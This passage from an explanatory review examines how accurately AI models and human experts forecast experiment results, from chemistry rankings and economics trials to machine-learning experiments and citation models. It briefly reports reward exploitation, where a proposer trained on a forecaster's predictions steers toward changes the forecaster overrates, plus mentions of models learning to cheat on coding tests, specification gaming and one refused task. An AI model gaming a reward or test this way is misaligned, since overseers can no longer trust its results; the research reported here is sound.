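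ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a candidate's predicted and actual place. With 13 candidates the denominator is 2,184, so a score of 0.75 means that the squared gaps add up to about 91, or seven per base. The typical base was therefore between two and three places out. Only one random ranking in twenty would have scored above 0.47, so this was a good forecast, and much better than the agents' average.

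Tu and colleagues describe an Astra run on this task in which the agent revised a draft that would have scored 0.818 and lowered its final score to 0.747. The agent had calculated that the reaction could easily take an alternative route, so it moved one base up the list. The calculation may have been correct without settling what happened in the flask, where several routes compete.

At maximum effort, Astra took a median of 4.8 times as long per task as at medium effort but scored 0.022 lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The data rule out a gain of more than about 0.03. A quarter of the way through a run, Astra typically had a draft as accurate as its final answer. In 317 runs across all the agents, the agent changed a complete draft before submitting it, and on average the changes made no difference.

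Choosing the right thing to calculate mattered much more. In a task about how efficiently eight organic molecules glow, every agent ran hours of quantum chemistry calculations. Five agents ranked the molecules by the processes that drain energy from the glowing state, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by how strongly the molecules emit light, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. The agents had no measurements to check that choice against, and more computing time didn't change that.

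### When the models agree and are wrong

Two agents' rankings for the same task had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other, but only 0.33 with the laboratory's measurements. On 81 of the 100 public tasks, the agents' rankings agreed more with each other than with the measurements. On one cancer task, 11 agents produced nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings, but their average score was 0.27.

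Part of the reason is that the agents share a preference for simple trends. When the candidates differed in a quantity such as temperature or concentration, the agents ranked a quarter of the groups almost strictly in order of that quantity, while only 11% of the real results followed such an order. The gap exists partly because Tu and colleagues had removed the experiments where a strict trend was correct, so the same habit would be right more often in ordinary research. But the agents followed trends even where the quantity was almost unrelated to the result. In a task with six copper-gold electrodes, seven agents ranked them in order of composition, four submitted the exact reverse, and all 11 scored about zero. Another agent, running a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, computed the reaction energy on each surface, accepted an irregular order and scored 0.54.

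Averaging the agents' rankings raised the score by 0.081 over the average submission, but shared errors limit the gain. The average of an unlimited number of similar agents would score only about 0.46, which is 0.33 divided by the square root of 0.52. If a laboratory gets the same answer from a dozen models, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen independent forecasts.

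The agents did tend to score higher on the tasks where they agreed more. Agreement is therefore a reason for somewhat more confidence in a forecast, though it can be badly misleading, as it was on the cancer task.

### Knowing which forecasts to trust

Forecasters who are usually wrong can still be useful if they can tell which of their forecasts are likely to be right. In Sehwag and colleagues' test, human experts were right on about 20% of questions overall. They also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. They were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. If 5% was their lowest accuracy at any rating, the most predictable group held at most about a fifth of the questions. A laboratory could skip or postpone some of the experiments in that group and run the rest.

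The models made the same ratings, but were right about 20% of the time regardless of the rating. Their confidence and difficulty ratings were similarly uninformative. They were more accurate on the questions that the human experts had called predictable, but couldn't identify those questions by examining their own answers. It would be sensible for a model to make the forecasts and a specialist to decide which ones to use.

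More computing power and web access didn't fix this. Agents stated the score they expected in 63 of the reports accompanying the laboratory rankings. They overestimated it by 0.20 on average, and their expectations barely correlated with the real scores (0.13). Typically, an agent varied the weights in its calculation, saw that the ranking hardly changed, and took this as a sign of accuracy without ever testing whether it was calculating the right thing. Low confidence could be just as misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 reported low confidence on a task about a strain sensor at four temperatures, but scored 0.978 when most agents got it badly wrong.

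Vivalt found the opposite in economics. Six models gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and for five of them the ranges contained between 75% and 83%. Wider ranges also went with larger errors, so the width partly indicated which results were hard to forecast. The difference from the natural-science questions can't be due only to newer models. Most of Vivalt's models were newer than the ones given those questions, but the agents that misjudged their laboratory rankings were newer still.

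The models also needed different knowledge for the trials and the chemistry tasks. A trial result can be hard to forecast simply because few people took part, and a model can work that out from the plan. Vivalt points out that the ranges cover this sampling noise as well as doubt about the true effect. A model could therefore give good ranges by knowing some statistics, without being able to tell a sound theory from a shaky one. In the chemistry tasks, the main doubt was whether the agent had understood the mechanism, which a model can't judge from a sample size.

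### Whether an explanation improves the forecast

Agents usually give a reason for the experiment they propose, and a good reason might make the result easier to predict. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Credit* by asking a model for the same forecast with and without an explanation. They ran the experiments on computers, not in a laboratory. In one set, each experiment changed how a small program learned to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would be active in toxicity tests. A version of DeepSeek V4 was asked to forecast how much the program's AUC would change.

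The forecaster received the plan alone, the plan with the explanation a model had written for it, or the plan with an explanation written for another run. It made each forecast twice.

| What the forecaster saw | Gap between its two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| Plan and its own explanation | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| Plan and another run's explanation | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |

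The explanations cut the gap between repeated forecasts by about 60%, but the error hardly changed. This is probably because an explanation often includes a predicted number, and the forecaster stays close to that number whether or not it is right. With a smaller version of DeepSeek, the explanations again made the forecasts more consistent, but the average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

The comparison with borrowed explanations is weak because they came from a run that made the same change to the same kind of program with a different random starting point. An explanation written for one run could easily suit the other. The comparison with the plan alone doesn't have this problem, and the explanations should have helped there if they contained anything new and true.

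The forecaster could use a good explanation. When the researchers themselves wrote a note describing a mechanism they knew was operating, its average error fell by 2.6 percentage points compared with the plan alone. Ning and colleagues tested only one family of models, mostly at a low effort setting, so stronger models may write more useful explanations. For now, if an agent's rationale makes everyone's forecasts converge, a reviewer has no reason to think the forecasts have become more accurate.

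### Why the scores differ so much

The headline figures in these tests run from 14% to 0.85, but they measure different things.

| Test | What the model had to do | Guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments (Hewitt and colleagues) | Simulate people to estimate effects | correlation 0 | 0.85 |
| Field experiments (Chen and colleagues) | Pick one of three conclusions | 33% | 78% |
| BrainBench (Neuroscience News) | Pick one of two summaries | 50% | 81% |
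| Natural sciences (Sehwag and colleagues) | Choose, explain or give a number | about 10–13% | 14–26% |
| Laboratory rankings (Tu and colleagues) | Put candidates in order | correlation 0 | 0.23–0.48 |

Some of the gap disappears when the results are compared by the share of pairs put in the right order. If effects and forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.85 means ordering about 82% of pairs correctly, close to the 81% on BrainBench. The typical laboratory ranking ordered 64% of pairs correctly, and the best agent averaged 70%. Those results are clearly worse, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 81% and 20%. The natural-science questions look hardest because many of them required a number or a full explanation, and a forecast with the right direction but the wrong size counted as a failure.

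The choice of experiments explains some of the remaining difference. The figure of 0.85 pools effects from 70 experiments on different subjects, so a model can score higher by predicting that some kinds of message have much larger effects than others. A laboratory ranking compares candidates within one experiment, after a chemist has narrowed the list to options worth trying. GPT-4's lower correlations on the megastudies, where the options are also more alike, suggest that this matters. The laboratory tasks also left out the easy trends, and the economics trials favoured well-described plans.

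Noise is a less convincing explanation for the low laboratory scores. If repeating an experiment gave an order that correlated only 0.8 with the original, a forecaster who knew the true order would still score about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8), far above any agent's average. Tu and colleagues had also tried to avoid comparisons between nearly equal measurements.

How much people have already written about a question probably matters more. Two of the unpublished experiments tested salt solutions used in batteries. When the agents ranked ten solutions by how well they conduct ions, all 13 agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked eight such solutions by the range of voltages each can withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07. Conductivity depends heavily on well-documented properties of the solvent, such as how thick it is, while the voltage range depends on reactions at the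 electrodes that are harder to predict. With only eight solutions, chance could explain much of the second result, but not the high scores on the first.

Survey experiments are closer to the conductivity task. People have written a lot about what persuades or offends them, and language models have trained on much of it. Neuroscience News reports that Bradley Love, who led the BrainBench work, took the models' success as a sign that a great deal of science "is not truly novel". Vivalt likewise asks what economists gain from trials whose results a model can already forecast well. If they are right, a high average score is little evidence that a model can predict the experiments that would surprise everyone. Those experiments are rare in any ordinary sample, so a model can get them all wrong with little effect on its average.

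## AI models' forecasts of machine-learning experiments

Automated AI research consists mostly of machine-learning experiments, so forecasts of those experiments are the most direct evidence on whether anyone can predict its results.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave forecasters descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of "jailbreaking" a model (tricking it into ignoring its safety rules), and asked which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. Each pair came from the results of a single published paper, because experiments in different papers often differ in more than the method.

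Their system combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 older pairs, with a program that found and summarised relevant earlier papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after the model's training cutoff. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. A version trained to write out its reasons before answering scored 48%.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave them 45 of the harder pairs. Five people judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%), no better than chance, while the system was right on 29 (64%). The best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, reached only 60%. The sample is small, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each answer, much less than they would before committing months to a project. Still, two-thirds of them had published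 on the topic they judged.

Researchers seldom publish a method that loses to its rivals, so a system could do well on published pairs by spotting which method was the paper's own, without understanding either one. But Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't lead it to pick that idea. They then had a language model suggest other features the system might rely on, such as how specialised an idea was, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the feature favoured the winner and 69% when it favoured the loser. Surface features may therefore account for some of its success, but not most of it.

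The cleanest test used unpublished ideas, about half of them from a language model. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Each test pair compared a new idea with an existing baseline. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (64%), and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. If most of the new ideas failed, always picking the baseline would also have scored above 50%.

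### How a two-way choice can score 20%

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. They trained a version of Qwen3 with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. The trained model picked the better method in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training. Before training, the small model scored 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

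The explanation is the scoring rule. Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list, so Mule and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. Someone who flips a coin for each answer will manage that on 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the pairs. A model that always picks the first idea listed will score zero, because it contradicts itself on every pair. If a model chooses by position on 60% of the pairs and has a settled but random preference on the other 40%, its score is

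0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The untrained model could therefore score 20% just by being inconsistent. After training, it gave the same answer in both orders on more than 85% of the pairs.

Wen and colleagues used the same rule, so they were too harsh in describing untrained models that scored about 50% as no better than random guessing. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of those. Some of the gain after training may have come from learning to answer consistently. The rule also put their system at a disadvantage against the researchers it was compared with, who answered each question only once.

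The 77.1% score is a poor guide to how well the small model would predict new results. Its training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years, and Qwen3 may have seen many of the results before this training began. On 705 newer pairs from outside language processing, the small model scored 46%, level with GPT-5. A version trained to reason before answering scored 49%. These scores beat the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each answer, but a model that picked one idea from each pair at random and stuck with it would score 50%.

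The written reasons were not always useful. Mule and colleagues found that one version came to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates.

### Predicting the size of a change

A laboratory that picks the winner still doesn't know how much it would gain. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave models only a description of a test and asked them to predict how well GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o had scored on it, from 0 to 100. On results from 2025 papers, GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the average score. Seven doctoral students tried a small sample and were off by 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from predicting the average. GPT-5's score estimates were rough, but it was well above chance at predicting which of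 two versions of a test would produce the higher score.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of size forecasts. The researchers took eight old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The tasks included recognising dog breeds, predicting taxi fares and detecting abusive comments. For each, they started from a working program that would have ranked near the middle of the competition.

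Three AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, then each proposed and implemented four changes to every program. They proposed two further changes to each of the four resulting programs, making 12 ideas per model for each task, or 288 in all. Removing failed runs and ideas with missing forecasts left 269. In one case, Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second model to the starting program and averaging the two sets of predictions, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

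Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, though the harmful ones had to be changes a competent researcher might propose in good faith. Five models then forecast the new score for every idea. They were given the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the exact code changes, but were not told whether the idea was meant to help.

To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of all the changes on that task. This table gives the results. The slope comes from a line fitted to each model's predictions as a function of the actual changes.

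| Forecaster | R² | √R² | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 69% |

The best forecaster therefore explained about half of the variation in results, but its R² ranged from 0.94 on the abusive-comments task to 0.39 on the dog-breeds task. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

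Two ideas show how uneven the forecasts were. One task was to predict whether people who asked strangers online for a free pizza would get one. Fable 5.1 proposed giving the program an input for whether the giver's username was known, which nearly reveals the answer, since a request with a known giver presumably succeeded. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54σ. For a task on dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights in part of the network, intending to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

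Getting the direction right on 82% of ideas is less impressive than it sounds, because the proposing models were told to improve the score with some ideas and worsen it with others. When told to improve it, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. When told to worsen it, they improved it anyway in 15%, 15% and 27% of cases, respectively. Someone who knew only the instruction behind each idea would therefore have been right about 74% of the time, more often than two of the five forecasters. The forecasters didn't see the instructions, but they may often have been able to guess them from the ideas. They wouldn't have that clue in ordinary research, where every proposal is meant to help.

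More reasoning helped the three strongest forecasters. Opus 5.5's R², for example, rose from 0.35 at its lowest effort setting to 0.49 at its highest. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas. When two different models implemented the same idea, the results were nearly the same for 58 of 66 ideas, so the forecasters' errors don't come mainly from ideas being too vague to implement consistently.

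### What the top-ranked idea is worth

A laboratory that can test only one of several ideas might pick the one a model ranks highest. Bansal and colleagues point out that, under simple assumptions, this idea yields on average √R² of the best idea's gain, or about 70% for Opus 5.5.

To see why, suppose that predictions and results are both bell-shaped and have a correlation of r, which is √R² when the forecasts are informative. If a prediction is z standard deviations above the average prediction, the expected result is r × z standard deviations above the average result. Among n ideas, the highest prediction is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on n. The best result is also m standard deviations above its own mean. So

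expected gain of the model's pick = r × m × σ

expected gain of the best idea = m × σ

and their ratio is r. With ten ideas, m is about 1.54, so the best idea beats the average one by 1.54σ and Opus 5.5's pick beats it by about 1.08σ. Both gains are measured from the average idea, so if most of the ideas do harm, the pick may still be worse than changing nothing.

The 70% figure is probably too high for ordinary research, because asking for harmful ideas as well as helpful ones spread the results out. As with the gym programmes, ideas that are all serious attempts at improvement should be harder to tell apart. If the variation that Opus 5.5 can predict had half its present standard deviation and the unpredictable variation stayed the same, R² would be 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.51), or 0.19, and the top-ranked idea would yield about 44% of the best idea's gain.

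Noise in the results, by contrast, makes the forecasts look less accurate than they are. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent error is chance variation in training, and even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 1.

### Do the models underestimate large changes?

Every slope in the table is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For ideas that raised the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of about 1.2σ on average. Their conclusion describes the data correctly, but it isn't a reason to scale the predictions up.

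Let P be the prediction and Y the result. A calibrated forecaster's predictions match the average result that follows them, so that ideas predicted to gain 1σ do gain 1σ on average. The slope that such a forecaster should have follows in three lines:

1. The slope of predictions on results is b = Cov(P, Y) / Var(Y).
2. Calibration means that the average of Y for a given P is P, so Cov(P, Y) = Var(P) and b = Var(P) / Var(Y).
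3. R² = Cov(P, Y)² / (Var(P) Var(Y)), which is then also Var(P) / Var(Y), so b = R².

A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49. The slope is below 1 because the largest results are partly due to things the forecaster couldn't have known, including luck. Reasonable forecasts therefore turn out too low for the biggest successes and too high for the biggest failures.

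For Opus 5.5, the slope of predictions on results, b, is 0.61. The slope of results on predictions, Cov(P, Y) / Var(P), gives the result to expect from a given prediction. It equals R²/b, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts a change of 1σ, the laboratory should expect about 0.8σ, so the model's predictions are more spread out than a calibrated forecaster's would be. The slope of results on predictions is 0.72 for Fable 5.1, 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.72 for GLM-5.3 and 0.62 for Kimi K3.

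All five models therefore exaggerate, as the human and AI forecasters of social experiments usually did. A laboratory that accepted the claim of underestimation and divided Opus 5.5's predictions by 0.61 would expect a gain of 1.64σ where the average result was 0.8σ, about half as much.

### Research taste and the next score

An agent doing research makes a series of such forecasts, because it chooses each experiment based on what it expects to learn. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure this skill separately from programming. The model under test acts as a "Researcher", which describes experiments in words and reads reports of the results. A second agent, the "Coder", writes and runs the code, and is always Claude Opus 4.8. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and 120 hours in total.

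For comparison, they hired 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These people used the same Coder under the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard that the models had to match.

Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, so it would need about 10 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 23. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed its score.

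Jaffe and Sherburn then tested forecasting directly, on 1,173 experiments that models and people had proposed during these attempts. The forecaster read the description of an experiment and the scores of the earlier ones in the same attempt, then predicted the next score. To make errors comparable across tasks, they divided each one by the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt, and capped the result at 2. If the score had usually moved by three points from one experiment to the next, a forecast that missed by 1.2 points would have a scaled error of 0.4.

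| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same score as the last experiment | 0.608 |
| Best score so far | 0.561 |
| Best AI models, approximately | 0.41 |
| Perfect knowledge of each experiment's average result | 0.211 |

The last row is a noise floor. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it by repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each, with different random starting points, and measuring how much the scores varied. The best models closed about half of the gap between repeating the last score and this floor, or about 43% if the gap is measured from the better of the two simple rules. They are probably somewhat closer to the true limit than these figures, because the floor leaves out differences in how the Coder might carry out the same description.

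The average error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. By contrast, the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months over the past year. Models have therefore become much more efficient at research without becoming much better at predicting the next score. They may be getting better at reacting to results or at thinking of good experiments, neither of which requires accurately forecasting any single experiment.

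Some evidence suggests that making forecasts helps an agent. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed when it would stop a run. It needed about 28% less computing time to reach the same score, but the interval around that estimate includes no improvement. The model also read more of the literature, so the forecasts may not have been the reason for any gain.

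The agents were weaker at judging whether a result was more than noise. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent that mistakes noise for progress will draw wrong conclusions from its results, which may make its later forecasts less accurate.

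### Learning from past experiments

A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments has results from similar experiments to forecast from, which the forecasters in Bansal and colleagues' test lacked. Such results seem to help more than extra reasoning. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, most of which involved training small language models from scratch. Producing the records took about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Each record describes a change and how much it improved or worsened the result.

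Claude Opus 5 then ranked changes it hadn't seen. In five of the settings, its rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. If the numbers are roughly bell-shaped, it put about 68% of pairs in the right order without records and 79% with them. Even 0.51 is higher than the 0.48 that the best agent reached on laboratory rankings in chemistry and biology, though the mix of candidates may explain some of the difference.

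Part of the benefit of records probably comes from simple lookup. In one setting, a program that only averaged the results of the most similar past changes had a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for Opus 5 without records and 0.90 with them. In a harder test, where the records came only from other settings, Opus 5's correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73 across five kinds of small language model, while the lookup program's was only 0.36.

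One failure shows why lookup transfers badly. Switching to a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, had improved results in several settings, so the lookup program predicted that the switch would improve a measure of loss by 0.018 for a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the switch made its loss worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted a worsening of 0.035.

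More reasoning made little difference. In one setting, Opus 5's rank correlation rose from 0.61 at low effort to 0.65 at maximum effort. With the records, it reached 0.89 even at low effort. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in that setting, and the worst model with the records beat the best model without them. They didn't test whether records of experiments on small models would help predict results for a model thousands of times larger, where a laboratory would most like to save money.

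Records also made the forecasts more useful for choosing experiments. When Opus 5 chose three changes out of sixteen, records from other settings roughly halved the shortfall from the best available change on average, but didn't help in one of the five settings. Over eight rounds of simulated research, records from other settings raised the best improvement found by 11.6%, and records from the same setting raised it by 15.8%.

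### When proposals follow the forecasts

All of these tests used ideas that nobody had chosen to exploit the forecaster's mistakes. That changes once an agent learns which proposals get high forecasts. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* by training a model to propose better experiments. The model wrote proposals, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol used records of 100 real experiments to predict how much each proposal would help, and the training rewarded proposals with high predictions.

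This method's appeal is its low cost. Lin and colleagues estimate that running 25,600 proposals on a fairly small language model would take more than a million hours on Nvidia's B200 chips and cost over $16 million. Their method needed 200 real runs. The trained 27-billion-parameter model then proposed changes that, on average, improved the results of real experiments more than twice as much as GPT-6 Sol's proposals did, at least for conventional language models.

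But the forecaster stayed better than chance only because Lin and colleagues kept adding new results to its records. With just the original 100 records, it ordered 72% of pairs of new proposals correctly early in the training and 37% by the end, much worse than a coin flip. When they periodically ran some of the proposals with the highest forecasts and added the results, it ordered 61% of pairs correctly at the end.

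A forecaster's accuracy can fall below 50% because the training steers proposals toward whatever the forecaster overrates. In one case, the forecaster predicted that a change to Nanochat's training method would help, but it did considerable harm. With fixed records, the share of Nanochat proposals that used the change grew from 30% to 79%. When Lin and colleagues added the real result to the records, the share fell to 8%. By the late stages with fixed records, many proposals probably contained something the forecaster overrated, and those with the most of it got the highest forecasts and the worst results.

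Checking the proposals with the highest forecasts also led to larger gains than checking the same number at random, presumably because training was about to reinforce the errors in those forecasts. This is a warning for systems that use forecasts to avoid running experiments. *MLE-World* (2026), for example, describes a model that predicts whether a program will run cleanly and what it will print, and uses its confidence to decide whether the program needs to run. If the model is confident and wrong, skipping the run leaves the error undetected. A forecaster's accuracy before agents start using it may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy a few months later.

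### What the tests leave out

These experiments are much smaller than the ones that matter most to a leading laboratory. In Bansal and colleagues' test, each run had to finish within 15 minutes. Each TasteVal attempt used a single chip, and most of the language models in Wang and colleagues' records had between 100 and 200 million parameters. A forecaster that ranks changes well at this scale could still miss effects that appear only in larger experiments.

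The tests also provide quick, clear feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher could not see its scores and knew only that somebody would evaluate the final result. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are large, but with only four tasks, either could be due to chance. Much AI research is more like these versions, because part of the work is deciding what to measure.

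In every test, the forecaster also knew which number it had to predict, such as a benchmark score or a loss, and never had to predict what else a change would do to the model. A forecaster could correctly predict that a new training method will raise a model's score on programming problems without foreseeing that the model will also learn to cheat on them.

A sample of 269 ideas is also too small to test whether a forecaster can predict rare, large successes. If one idea in 500 led to a breakthrough, such a sample would contain no breakthroughs about 58% of the time. Even if it contained one, a single case couldn't show whether a forecaster who predicted it was skilled or lucky.

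There may also have been few novelties to forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers submitted by how far they departed from published methods. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so this isn't only a weakness of the models. Forty hours of computing on a set problem may favour recombining known methods.

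Results are similar for work without such a narrow target. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings.

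Models sometimes think of a good idea but don't try it. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes two models that tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Most of their roughly 23% improvement came from shortening the training schedule. Both considered training on smaller images first and enlarging them later, the idea that let Claude Fable set a record, but neither tried it. A forecasting test built from completed experiments never includes this kind of mistake, because an experiment that wasn't run has no result to compare with a forecast.

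The agents' habits probably make their research easier to predict for now. A forecaster who has read the literature will recognise most of what the agents propose, and records of similar experiments will often exist. If agents become more inventive, they'll propose more experiments unlike any on record, and forecasts could get worse even as the forecasting models improve.

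## Predicting citations, research directions and breakthroughs

Nobody can forecast an experiment's result until someone has proposed the experiment. People who fund or oversee research also want to know which ideas scientists will combine next and which findings will matter. Citations provide a record of both, because they show which earlier papers each new paper builds on. Most attempts to predict the course of science use that record, so they largely predict what scientists will pay attention to.

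### A formula for citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model of how a paper collects citations. It assumes that papers with many citations attract more, because more people come across them, and that interest in any paper eventually fades. It also gives each paper a "fitness", which stands for how strongly other scientists respond to it. These assumptions give the rate of new citations:

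dc/dt = λ × (m + c) × P(t)

Here c is the number of citations so far, λ is the fitness, and m is the number of references in a typical paper, set to 30. P(t) describes how interest rises and fades with the paper's age, and is bell-shaped when age is on a logarithmic scale. Adding up the rate over time gives the total:

c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ) / σ

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, so it rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. The number μ sets how soon the citations come, and σ sets how spread out they are. Once Φ reaches 1, the total is m(e^λ − 1), which depends only on fitness.

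For one physics paper, the best fit was λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2, with age in days. The middle column of this table is calculated from those values. The last column is for an invented paper with λ = 6, μ = 8.57 and σ = 1.64.

| Years since publication | Citations, fitted paper | Citations, invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 33 | 29 |
| 5 | 113 | 112 |
| 10 | 231 | 324 |
| 30 | 422 | 1,662 |
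| No limit | 499 | 12,073 |

For five years the two papers are nearly impossible to tell apart, but after 30 years one has four times as many citations as the other. Early citations alone may therefore not be enough to determine all three numbers.

Wang, Song and Barabási forecast citations by fitting the model to each paper's first five years and extending the curve. For physics papers from the 1960s, 93.5% of the citation totals after 30 years were inside the predicted range. The range covered about two standard deviations either side of the most likely path, which should contain about 95% of results, so the forecasts were well calibrated. But a very wide range could also contain 93.5% of the results, so this figure doesn't show how precise the forecasts were.

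Wang, Mei and Hicks repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) and got absurd values for 14.75% of papers, including a λ above 10, which implies that a paper will eventually have more than 660,000 citations. They found that using the early citation count as the forecast worked better. In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's creators blamed overfitting, meaning the curve had followed accidental bumps in the early data. They said that penalising extreme values during the fit, a standard remedy, would prevent this, and that their model beat the early citation count even without the penalty.

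Forecasts of total citations also look better than they are because part of the total is already known. In the fitted example, 113 of the 422 citations at year 30, more than a quarter, had arrived by year five. Forecasts of a researcher's h-index have the same problem because the index never falls. The h-index is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013) reported that a study had questioned a formula's power to predict the h-index.

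### Papers that scientists notice late

The model is least accurate for the papers people most want to identify. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, studied 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 that had at least 10 citations within five years. They fitted several models to each paper's first ten years of citations and predicted its total after 50 years. About a third of the papers had received most of their citations within two years, and for these the best forecast was that nobody would cite them again. The 2013 model was the most accurate for the rest.

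However, it missed by about 40% on average for 374 papers whose citations kept accelerating for around twenty years. About 60% of these ended up among the most-cited tenth of all the papers, making up nearly half of that tenth. Two years after publication, the 374 papers had about as many citations as the others. Reia and Fontanari grouped the papers by their full 50-year citation histories, so a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which ones needed a different model.

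Some papers take even longer to attract many citations. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks became widely cited about four decades after publication, when network science emerged as a field. Older papers on superconductivity got a burst of citations in the 1980s, after physicists discovered materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their model can't predict such cases. To predict that a neglected paper will become important, a forecaster may first have to predict the later discovery that makes it useful.

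### Early warning from a paper's network

James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT tried to identify influential papers sooner by using more than citation counts. Their program, DELPHI, analyzes a network of papers, authors and institutions. According to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*, it learns how high-impact papers spread through the network early on, then looks for similar patterns in new papers. A paper counts as high-impact if, five years after publication, it ranks in the top 5% for centrality in the network, adjusted for age. The program uses 29 measures, such as how many different researchers cite the paper and how its authors' h-indices change.

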